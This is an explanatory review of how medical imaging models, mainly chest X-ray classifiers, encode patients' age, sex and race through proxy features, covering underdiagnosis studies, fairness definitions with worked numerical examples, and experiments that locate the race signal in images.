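# Proxy features for age, sex and race in medical imaging models: how explainability methods find them, and whether removing them removes bias

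## How a medical image can stand in for a patient's age, sex or race

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the retina and predicts something about the patient, usually the probability of one or more diseases. Many of these models receive only the image, not the patient's age, sex or race. But all three correlate with features of the image, and a model that has learned to detect disease may have learned those features too.

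Age, sex and race are *sensitive attributes*, which are patient characteristics on which unequal treatment is a concern. A *proxy feature* is something in the image that correlates with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it, as the shadow of breast tissue on a chest X-ray can stand in for sex. Explainability methods, which researchers use to work out what a model's output depends on, can help find such features. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether removing a proxy makes a model treat patients more equally.

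### From image to diagnosis

Much of the research uses chest X-rays, often with DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers. The image enters as a grid of brightness values, say 256 by 256, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of earlier layers. The next-to-last layer produces a list of 1,024 numbers, called the *embedding*. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) explains that the last layer, called the prediction layer, gives each of these numbers a weight and combines them into a probability. A model that covers 14 findings computes 14 probabilities from the same embedding, using a different set of weights for each finding.

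Training sets the weights. Each training image comes with a label y for each finding, 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The network outputs a probability p, and the computer calculates a loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when the network gives a high probability to the right answer and grows very large when the network is confidently wrong. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Because the loss is calculated only from labels and probabilities, any feature that lowers it can gain influence, whether or not a radiologist would accept that feature as a sign of disease.

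A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes models that predicted pneumonia by recognising where the X-ray came from, and COVID-19 models that worked in much the same way. If most of one hospital's patients in the training data are sick, a model can easily lower its loss by recognising that hospital.

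Researchers find out what an embedding contains by freezing the network and replacing its prediction layer with a new one, trained on the same 1,024 numbers to predict something else, such as the patient's sex. This simple classifier is called a *linear probe*.

The usual score for a probe or a diagnostic model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. A clinic also needs a threshold above which the model calls an image positive. Two error measures depend on that threshold, sensitivity (the share of images with the finding that the model calls positive) and the false positive rate (the share of images without the finding that it calls positive).

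A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make more errors in one of them, which is a central point of *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model gives two healthy patients in group A scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two sick patients 0.6 and 0.8. In group B, every score is 0.15 lower. The AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group, but at a shared threshold of 0.5 the model detects both sick patients in group A and only one in group B.

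### The X-ray collections and their labels

Three public collections supply most of the chest X-rays. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the processed version of MIMIC-CXR, which comes from emergency-department patients in Boston. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released the Stanford collection, and *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added the written reports and patients' race, ethnicity and insurance. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expands the collection that *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced with eight disease labels.

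| Collection | Hospital and years | Images | Race available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Yes, through linked hospital records |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Yes, in CheXpert Plus |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, 1992–2015 | 112,120, frontal views only | No |

Software extracted the labels for these images from reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care. Irvin and colleagues' program searches the report's summary for phrases that name a finding, then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "No pleural effusion" yields a negative label for effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), while "cannot exclude pneumothorax" yields an uncertain one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The program then merges the mentions into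 14 labels, including "No Finding", which applies when the report contains no positive or uncertain pathology.

These labels are noisy, and "No Finding" is among the noisier ones. When a radiologist checked 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, Johnson and colleagues found that only 38% of the software's "No Finding" labels were correct. The sample was deliberately rich in disease, with just 30 truly clear reports, so the figure for the whole collection is probably higher. Stronger evidence comes from Chambon and colleagues, who scored several versions of the automatic labels by F1, a measure that combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best version reached 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports, but no version exceeded 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the images. The image comparison used only 154 cases. Because software derives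 the labels in these collections from doctors' reports, if doctors overlooked a disease more often in one group of patients, the labels would contain the same omission, and a test against those labels could not reveal it.

### Where proxies come from

The most obvious proxies are anatomical. Breast tissue, which lies over the lower lungs on a frontal X-ray, can indicate sex. *Gender- and Age-Associated Variations in the Prevalence of Atelectasis, Effusion, and Nodules* (2025) describes sex differences in the rib cage and lung volume. Bone density may be a proxy for age, since bones thin over the years. It may also be a proxy for race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that Black patients have a higher adjusted bone mineral density than White patients and lose it more slowly.

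Other proxies come from disease and care. Heart failure is more common in old age, and it often enlarges the heart and causes pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), so these signs carry some information about age. Heart failure is then a *confounder*, a variable that correlates both with the sensitive attribute and with the label or the image. A proxy of this kind need not be a shortcut. An enlarged heart is also a legitimate reason to suspect disease, and a model that didn't use it would be worse. Disease rates in the image collections also differ by race. In the samples that Glocker and colleagues used, 41% of the CheXpert images of White patients had a pleural effusion label, compared with 33% of those of Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 27% and 16%. A pleural effusion is therefore a weak clue to race in both datasets.

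The way an image is acquired, including the machine, view, exposure and contrast settings, can also act as a proxy. A patient who can stand usually has a posteroanterior X-ray, in which the beam enters from the back. For a patient who cannot, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take an anteroposterior view, from the front, which makes the heart look larger. The choice of view therefore depends on how ill the patient is. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) analysed 112,104 NIH images and found that the odds of a consolidation label (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) were 3.27 times as high in the anteroposterior view, after adjustment for age and sex. Men made up 58.5% of the anteroposterior images and 55.2% of the others, so in that collection the view is only a weak proxy for sex, although a model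 could use it as a shortcut to the label. These relationships could differ at a hospital that decides differently who gets a bedside X-ray. Johnson and colleagues mention that some images also contain text about where they were taken, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit.

It makes sense to ask which tissue reveals a patient's age or sex. Bones, arteries and lungs change with age, and anatomy differs by sex, even though hospitals record sex in different ways. Race is different. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct that arises from how others see a person and how that person identifies, and they warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, add that its boundaries are unclear and that people's answers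 can vary with age, socioeconomic level and acculturation. A patient's recorded race can also differ between hospital admissions, so for MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues had to use the value that appeared most often.

Features in a medical image can correlate with a patient's race through ancestry, living conditions, illness, access to care, or the hospital and machine used, but no organ's appearance makes a person Black or White. Which of these factors matter, and how much, can vary by city or country. Race may therefore have no single proxy, and a feature that doesn't explain all of the racial signal in an image may still explain part of it.

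### Encoding, reliance and subgroup gaps

In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a small pleural effusion. A model gives her X-ray an effusion score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so it misses the effusion. Three different questions arise about sex and this model.

*Encoding* is the degree to which an attribute can be predicted from the model's embedding. For example, a linear probe trained on other patients might predict a patient's sex from the 1,024 numbers in her embedding. Researchers measure encoding over many patients because one correct prediction could be luck.

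*Reliance* is how much the diagnosis would change if the attribute's signal changed or disappeared. Suppose the same X-ray lacked the visual signs of her sex, but the fluid, the heart and everything else stayed the same. If the score rose to 0.60, the model relied on those signs, and they caused it to miss the diagnosis. If the score stayed at 0.45, something else caused the miss.

A *subgroup gap* is a difference in some performance measure between groups of patients. For example, a model might miss a larger share of women with effusions than of men with effusions. A gap can't be identified from one patient's X-ray alone, and whether one exists depends on the measure, since a model can have equal AUROC for two groups but unequal sensitivity.

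A model can encode a patient's sex without using it to make a diagnosis. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, a for the whiteness at the base of the lungs and b for the size of the breast shadow, and the prediction layer calculates the effusion score as 3a + 0b. A probe can predict sex from b, but changing b does not change the score. If the layer used 3a − 0.5b instead, the embedding would be the same, but the diagnosis would rely partly on the breast shadow. Real embeddings are much harder to inspect because none of their 1,024 numbers has a predefined meaning. Glocker and colleagues point out that the prediction layer can use racial information only if the embedding contains it, but that finding it there does not prove the layer uses it.

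A gap in error rates can also exist without reliance on a proxy. For example, the women in the test data may have had smaller effusions than the men, or the software may have made more labelling errors on their reports. A model may also rely on a proxy and still have equal error rates across groups. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the three quantities separately on the same networks and found that they diverged.

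### The underdiagnosis finding of 2021

The concern that started much of this work was about a gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 models on each of the three collections and on all of them combined, 707,626 images in total. The models saw only the images, and every patient group shared one threshold. The authors looked at the "No Finding" label, for which a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. They called the share of such patients the *underdiagnosis rate*:

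underdiagnosis rate of a group = P(model outputs "No Finding" | patient is in the group and has a finding)

In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly called sick patients healthy more often when the patients were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in more than one of these groups were often underdiagnosed even more. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more than White women. The groups that the models wrongly called healthy more often were also wrongly called sick less often, whereas random noise would have increased both kinds of error.

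In the NIH collection, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The paper suggests two possible reasons: the collection includes few very old patients, and the hospital admits people because they have an illness that its institutes are studying.

This design showed that the models made different errors for different groups, but it did not measure whether the models relied on sex or race signals in the images. The makeup of the test data was another possible explanation for the differences. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets so that the race groups had similar ages and disease rates, most of the racial difference in "No Finding" errors disappeared. This did not happen for pleural effusion, and in CheXpert the models were also worse at ranking Black patients' images.

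Newer models and stricter tests have followed the 2021 result, but the differences in error rates have not disappeared. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a newer type of model, trained on images together with text, and found that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models for 13 specific findings, leaving out "No Finding", so a false positive in their study is a false alarm rather than a missed disease. Within the Boston hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. At Stanford, it differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100. AUROC did not differ significantly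 between race groups in any model at either hospital.

That looks like the shifted scores of groups A and B, which is a reason to check the threshold before retraining the model. But it doesn't show that the models rank all groups equally well. The typical AUROC difference between race groups in Boston was 0.060, and it would have had to be about 0.082 to be statistically significant.

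## Why withholding the attribute does not guarantee equal treatment: the theory

The models in the 2021 underdiagnosis study never received a patient's sex or race, and their error rates still differed between groups. Under the simplest fairness rule, *fairness through unawareness*, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017, *Counterfactual Fairness*). Any diagnostic model that receives only the image satisfies this rule.

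Withholding an attribute does not ensure equal treatment when the remaining inputs still encode it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that a classifier without access to the attribute will find a *redundant encoding* of it in other features and compute essentially the same function. No single feature has to be a strong clue. Suppose 25 features of an image each match a patient's sex 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 such features is right about 98% of the time. Deleting one known proxy from an image may therefore do very little to stop a model from inferring the attribute.

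Withholding the attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who knows only the colour of the car will overcharge them, while one who also knows their race can discount the part of the colour preference that goes with race and so measure aggressive driving better. Similarly, a model that treated small lungs as a sign of disease but had no information about sex could raise too many false alarms for women, who have smaller lungs on average.

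### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, there are two groups of 1,000 patients. In group 1, 40% have a disease, and in group 2, 10% do. A sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The X-ray also contains a proxy that matches the patient's group 95% of the time. A model uses these frequencies to calculate each patient's probability of disease from whatever inputs it has, and classifies the patient as sick if the probability exceeds 0.5.

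The example needs two independence assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same disease status, the sign is equally common in both groups. The second is that, within each group, the proxy is unrelated to the disease and to the sign. The proxy therefore helps predict the disease only because it helps predict the group.

In group 1, 320 of the 400 sick patients and 120 of the 600 healthy ones have the sign. In group 2, 80 of the 100 sick patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones have it.

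Suppose the model has access to each patient's group. A group 1 patient with the sign has the disease with probability 320/(320 + 120), or 73%. For a group 2 patient with the sign, the probability is 80/(80 + 180), or 31%. Patients without the sign are far below the threshold in both groups. The model therefore detects 80% of the sick patients in group 1 and none of those in group 2.

In the next case, the group is withheld but the proxy stays in the image. Among patients with the sign, 308 of the 431 whose proxy points to group 1 are sick (71%), compared with 92 of the 269 whose proxy points to group 2 (34%). Only patients whose proxy points to group 1 can cross the threshold, so the model detects 76% of the sick patients in group 1 and 4% of those in group 2.

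Without the group or the proxy, the model can use only the sign. Of the 700 patients with the sign, 400 (57%) are sick, so the model classifies all 700 as sick. It now detects 80% of the sick patients in both groups, but a positive result is correct 73% of the time in group 1 and only 31% of the time in group 2.

| Inputs | Sick patients detected (group 1 / group 2) | Healthy patients called sick (group 1 / group 2) | Positive results that are right (group 1 / group 2) | Errors among all 2,000 patients |
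|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and group | 80% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 73% / no positives | 300 |
| Sign and proxy | 76% / 4% | 19% / 1% | 73% / 31% | 315 |
| Sign only | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 73% / 31% | 400 |

The proxy makes the model more accurate overall, which is why ordinary training favours it. All of the improvement comes from group 2, where the model gives 171 fewer false alarms but misses 76 more sick patients. In group 1, errors rise slightly, from 200 to 210.

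The threshold matters as much as the proxy in this example. Barocas and colleagues point out that 0.5 is the best threshold only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is a little over twice as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 0.3, and at that threshold all three models make the same decisions. They classify everyone with the sign as sick and detect 80% of the sick people in both groups.

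### What makes a feature a proxy

In terms of probability, a feature Q is a proxy for an attribute A in some population if, for at least one value of each,

P(A = a | Q = q) ≠ P(A = a)

In the worked example, a proxy that points to group 1 raises the probability that the patient belongs to group 1 from 50% to 95%. The sign of disease is also a weak proxy by this definition. Of the 700 patients who have the sign, 440 (63%) belong to group 1, simply because more people in group 1 are sick.

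Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define a proxy more strictly, using logic. They call Q a proxy for A if, in some context described without mentioning Q or A, background knowledge leaves A undetermined but adding the value of Q determines it. The description must also fit at least one possible person. Their example comes from a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. Among single applicants, "car" therefore implies "man". This definition suits records with yes-or-no entries, but it would exclude the 95% proxy above because that proxy is sometimes wrong, as most proxies in medical images probably are.

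Neither definition tells us whether a model uses the proxy. For that, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a causal condition, called no proxy discrimination:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Q = q′))

Ŷ is the model's decision, and "do" means setting the feature to a value, not selecting patients who already have that value. The model with the sign and the proxy fails this condition because switching the proxy on the X-ray of a patient with the sign would lower the probability from 71% to 34% and change the decision.

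An imperfect proxy is also a poor substitute for the attribute when someone checks a model for bias. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that fairness with respect to a proxy does not imply fairness with respect to the true attribute. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and the proxy puts five patients from each in the wrong group. A model flags ten patients, all from group 1, including the five that the proxy puts in group 2. An auditor who had only the proxy would count five flagged patients in each group and see no difference.

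### Causal routes from the attribute to the prediction

A feature can become a proxy in several ways, and whether a model should use it depends partly on how it did. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, describe four causal pathways from a sensitive attribute to a medical image, through the body's baseline appearance, the way a disease looks, and the selection of patients into the data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, add a route through the labels. Together with the acquisition differences described earlier, they give roughly these routes:

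| Route | Example | Might it be legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute → anatomy → image → prediction | Breast tissue covers the lower lungs | Yes, if it helps the model tell tissue from fluid |
| Attribute → disease → image → prediction | Heart failure is more common in old age and enlarges the heart | Usually, if the difference in risk is real |
| Attribute → appearance of the disease → image → prediction | A collapsed lung looks different in a smaller chest | Yes, the model needs to recognise both forms |
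| Attribute → care and equipment → image → prediction | One group has more bedside X-rays | Rarely, since a machine is not a sign of disease |
| Attribute → who enters the dataset → learned disease rate → prediction | A hospital admits mainly the sickest members of one group | No, if the rate differs where the model will be used |
| Attribute → label → what the model learns → prediction | Doctors overlook a disease more often in one group | No, the model would learn to repeat the omission |

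One feature can lie on several routes. For instance, the view of a bedside X-ray reflects both how ill the patient is and how the hospital works.

Jones and colleagues offer a formal test for whether the attribute's features matter in a dataset. They divide the image into features caused by the disease, X_Z, and features caused by the attribute, X_A, and call the data unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

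where Y is the label. In other words, once a model has the disease features, the attribute features should add nothing. If we treat the proxy in the worked example as one of these attribute features, that dataset fails the test, because the proxy changes the probability for a patient with the sign from 57% to either 71% or 34%. But failing it does not make the use of the proxy wrong. Disease rates can differ for physiological reasons, and Jones and colleagues leave it to an expert in the field to decide which differences are fair.

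### Group fairness and counterfactual invariance

*Group fairness* means that some statistic is equal across groups. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many proposed versions to three, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis come to roughly the following:

- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group. The model calls the same share of each group sick.
- *Equalized odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for sick patients (y = 1) and for healthy ones (y = 0). Sensitivity and the false positive rate are equal.
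- *Calibration by group*: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, where R is the model's score. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of disease in every group.

The model that uses only the sign satisfies equalized odds. It does not satisfy demographic parity, since it classifies 44% of group 1 and 26% of group 2 as sick. It also isn't calibrated by group, because a score of 57% corresponds to an actual risk of 73% in one group and 31% in the other. The model that also uses the group is perfectly calibrated but badly violates equalized odds. More generally, when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect risk score can't be both calibrated by group and distributed the same way across groups among the sick and among the healthy, except in degenerate cases.

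A model that reports the true risks in the worked example, 73% and 31%, gives the same sign a different score depending on the group. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that this is itself a form of different treatment. They propose calibrating every group to one shared prevalence instead. If that prevalence is 25%, both scores become 57%.

Their experiments were about chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and not about demographic groups. A model that had learned to detect the drain had an AUROC of 0.995 on images where relying on the drain gave the right answer and 0.23 where it gave the wrong one. Recalibrating to a shared prevalence made both 0.73. This makes sense for drains because doctors insert them after the diagnosis. But if two groups of patients really differ in prevalence, a shared prevalence gives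 both groups the wrong risk. This kind of equal treatment also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, which is the information that unawareness withholds.

*Counterfactual invariance* compares a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient instead of comparing groups. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, who test it with generated X-rays, call a model counterfactually invariant to A if

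E[Ŷ | do(A = a), U = u] = E[Ŷ | do(A = a′), U = u]

for all values of the attribute, where U is everything else about the patient and the image that the attribute does not determine. E stands for the average prediction. The closely related definition of counterfactual fairness in Kusner and colleagues comes with a three-step calculation: infer the unobserved background factors from what is known about the person, change the attribute, and work out everything that would change as a result. The result depends on a causal model that specifies what the attribute causes.

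### Why invariance need not produce equal error rates

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) show in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that an image classifier can treat groups unequally even if changing a patient's sex or race would never change its diagnosis. This can happen because an image can contain a feature G that is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. A counterfactual change to the attribute leaves G as it was, so a model can rely heavily on G and still give the same diagnosis.

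In the worked example, suppose the proxy is the hospital's X-ray machine, and group 1 happens to live near a hospital with a newer one. Changing a patient's group while keeping the hospital fixed does not change the machine, so the model's prediction stays the same for every patient. The model is therefore invariant, but it still detects 76% of sick patients in one group and 4% in the other. If the proxy were breast tissue, changing the patient's sex would change it, and the test would reveal the problem.

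Jung and colleagues used an image editor to change visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline, in photographs of faces, and had people discard the bad edits. One of their classifiers predicted whether a person had blond hair. With ordinary training, its answer changed for 10.3% of the edited faces. Training it to give the same answer for each original and its edited version reduced this to 2.5%, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Here G was probably hair length, which is correlated with a beard or a jawline but not caused by either. When the researchers edited only hair length, the ordinary model changed its answer for 15% of the images, and the one trained on the edited pairs did so for 20%.

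Under the paper's theorem, a counterfactually fair classifier's gap in equalized odds can be no larger than a measure of how strongly the model responds to G. This is an upper limit, so a model that responds to G may still have a small gap. The paper also presents a training method that made the model less sensitive to hair length. It reduced the gap to 13 points while keeping the share of changed answers at 4.4%, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. The two kinds of fairness can therefore be compatible, but this requires a separate check for features like G. The theorem is not specific to faces, and the view and the machine are obvious candidates for G in a chest X-ray.

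### The case against demographically invariant models

If withholding the attribute doesn't work, developers could try to stop the model from encoding it at all. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that such a model may be neither fair nor desirable. They examine the possible meanings of "invariant" in turn.

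The most literal meaning is that the embedding Z has the same distribution in every group, so that nobody can infer the group from it. The prediction depends only on Z, so it must have the same distribution too, which is demographic parity. But a correct model should call more people sick in a group where more people are sick. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a later version of the argument with new experiments, state the cost as a bound:

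e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Here e is the error rate in each group and π is the prevalence. With prevalences of 40% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 30%, however good the model. With 1,000 patients in each group, a perfect model would label 400 patients as sick in group 1 and 100 in group 2. If it had to label 250 as sick in each group, it would miss 150 sick patients in group 1 and wrongly label 150 healthy patients as sick in group 2.

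A weaker requirement is that the embedding has the same distribution in every group among patients with the same label. This allows for differences in prevalence and guarantees equalized odds, but it generally conflicts with calibration by group. It also ignores differences between groups among patients with the same label. Suppose the women with effusions mostly have small ones and the men mostly have large ones. To match the distributions, the network has to give a woman's small effusion the same embedding as a man's large one. A man and a woman with the same amount of fluid would then get different scores, which most people who ask for invariance want to avoid.

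That leaves counterfactual invariance, which does concern how a model treats similar patients. Petersen and colleagues object that nobody has a clear account of what to hold fixed when a patient's sex is changed. Birth sex affects the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue, the size of organs and the way some diseases look. If all of these change along with sex, the counterfactual replaces a typical woman with a typical man, and the requirement comes close to the weaker one above and shares its drawbacks. If only some of them change, someone has to decide which, and needs a correct causal diagram and usually measurements of every variable in it.

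Petersen and colleagues also think that encoding can be useful. A network could learn the parts of sex or ancestry that matter for a diagnosis on a continuous scale, without sorting people into categories such as "Black" or "female". This might work better for patients who don't fit the categories. They admit that this picture is highly idealised. They conclude that encoding alone is not a fairness violation, and that researchers should measure a model's performance in each group.

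The best reply is that this argument concerns perfect invariance, and that the harm from removing information depends on whether the information is true. If group 2 has a prevalence of 10% only because doctors missed most of its cases, a model that ignores the group loses accuracy only as measured against wrong labels. Jones and colleagues prove that, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing the attribute from an embedding loses some useful information if it removes anything the model would otherwise have encoded. When the training data contain a false association that will be absent where the model is used, the proof no longer applies and removal could help. In their experiments, it helped mainly when they had corrupted the images of one group and the attribute was easy to read from the image. It provided little benefit when they had changed the disease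 rates or the labels, so even this reply applies to a fairly narrow range of cases.

The proof also assumes that an ordinary model encodes only what it needs for the diagnosis, and real networks seem to encode far more. Parikh and colleagues trained models to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) on CheXpert images, after removing half of the positive cases among women to create a difference in prevalence. Probes could predict sex from the ordinary model's embedding with an AUROC of 0.98. Pushing the embedding towards literal invariance reduced this to 0.62. The AUROC for edema hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.83, and the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Using the weaker requirement of invariance only among patients with the same label reduced the gap further, to 0.02, and the AUROC for edema was again 0.83.

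These results don't contradict the bound, because the embeddings still contained some information about sex. They suggest that a model can drop a good deal of unnecessary encoding and remain almost as accurate, and Parikh and colleagues recommend limiting encoding to what accurate and fair prediction requires. But the scores became less reliable as probabilities. The gap between the average score and the true disease rate had differed by 0.01 between the sexes, and this difference grew to 0.10 under the literal requirement and 0.07 under the weaker one.

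## Predicting the attribute from the image and testing candidate proxies

A network can encode a patient's age, sex or race only if the image contains information about it. The most direct way to check is to train a network to predict the attribute instead of a disease, using the patient's record as the label. If the network succeeds on new patients, researchers can look for the source of the information by trying to predict the attribute from one suspected proxy alone, or by removing the proxy from the images and training again.

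By 2021, researchers had predicted age and sex from several kinds of medical image, including retinal photographs. But according to Gichoya and colleagues, most radiologists assumed that recognising a patient's race from such images was almost impossible.

### Race prediction at several hospitals

Gichoya and colleagues used nine image collections. MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta each contain more than 220,000 chest X-rays. The other six contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The label was patients' self-reported race, which was Asian, Black or White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded Hispanic ethnicity in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few.

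The main network architecture for chest X-rays was ResNet-34. For each race, the AUROC measures how well a network separates patients of that race from all others. Each network's AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection it was trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections without retraining. The lowest were for Asian patients at Emory, who made up 4% of that collection. For Black patients, no AUROC was below 0.95.

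A network that had learned only a quirk of one hospital's machines should have done much worse elsewhere, but a proxy shared by all three hospitals could still explain the transfer. For example, if Black patients had bedside X-rays more often than White patients in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, a network could use the X-ray view as a clue to race at all three.

Networks could also tell Black from White patients in other kinds of image. The AUROC was 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 at two other hospitals), about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 for mammograms.

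### Suspected proxies on their own

To find out what the networks were using, Gichoya and colleagues listed features that might differ by race and tried to predict race from their recorded values, without any image. For body build they used body-mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height). For disease they used the 14 labels that come with each public collection.

| Suspected proxy | Collection | AUROC from the proxy alone | AUROC from the images |
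|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | at most 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | at most 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory chest X-rays | at most 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers also tested the networks within groups of similar patients. Among patients with a similar BMI, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, whereas a network that recognised race mainly through body weight should fail in such a group. Results were also similar for men and women and across age groups. Among patients whose X-rays were labelled "No Finding", the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95, so visible disease can't be the only source of the signal.

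One result doesn't fit this pattern. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUROC of only 0.75, which the paper includes in its list of experiments but doesn't discuss in the main text. Balancing the diseases may have left far fewer training images, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to proxies. But disease may also contribute more than the labels alone suggest.

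Bone density was another candidate, since Black patients have denser bones on average. Dense tissue looks bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues clipped every pixel at 60% of full brightness and trained new networks on the result. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. Clipping removes differences among the brightest pixels, but a bone may keep its outline, and the researchers could not check how much bone remained visible.

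### Filters, patches and masks

Another set of experiments removed parts of the image without assuming what the proxy was. One method relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves carry the overall shapes and shading, and fine waves carry edges and texture. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, explain the steps:

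1. A Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains and arranges the values on a plane, with the broadest waves in the centre.
2. A low-pass filter sets everything outside a central circle of diameter d to zero, which leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter sets everything inside the circle to zero, which leaves only fine detail.
3. The inverse transform turns the remaining waves back into an image.
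4. A new network trains on the filtered images and tries to predict race.

With the low-pass filter, the score fell sharply only at a diameter of about 10, when the images were already very blurred. With the high-pass filter, it remained high for diameters up to 100, by which point the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the image was an X-ray. Race information is therefore present in both the broad shading and the fine texture, so removing one of them doesn't remove all of it.

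Shrinking the images gave a similar result. The AUROC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more and still better than chance at 4 by 4. A 4 by 4 image contains little more than the brightness of large areas of the chest, which depends on body build and on how staff took and processed the X-ray.

The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. In Banerjee and colleagues' results, blacking out any one patch and retraining left the AUROC for White patients against everyone else at 0.90 or 0.91. This makes it unlikely that the signal was a text marker in one corner. They then trained networks on a single patch:

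| Row of the image | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Any patch in the top row is almost as good as the whole image. The bottom centre patch contains little information about race.

Two further tests used the original network without retraining it. In the first, the researchers showed it either the lungs alone or the image with the lungs removed. It did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best on whole images. In the second, they made saliency maps, heat maps meant to show which pixels mattered to a prediction, and covered the highlighted region with a rectangle. Gichoya and colleagues report that the AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67.

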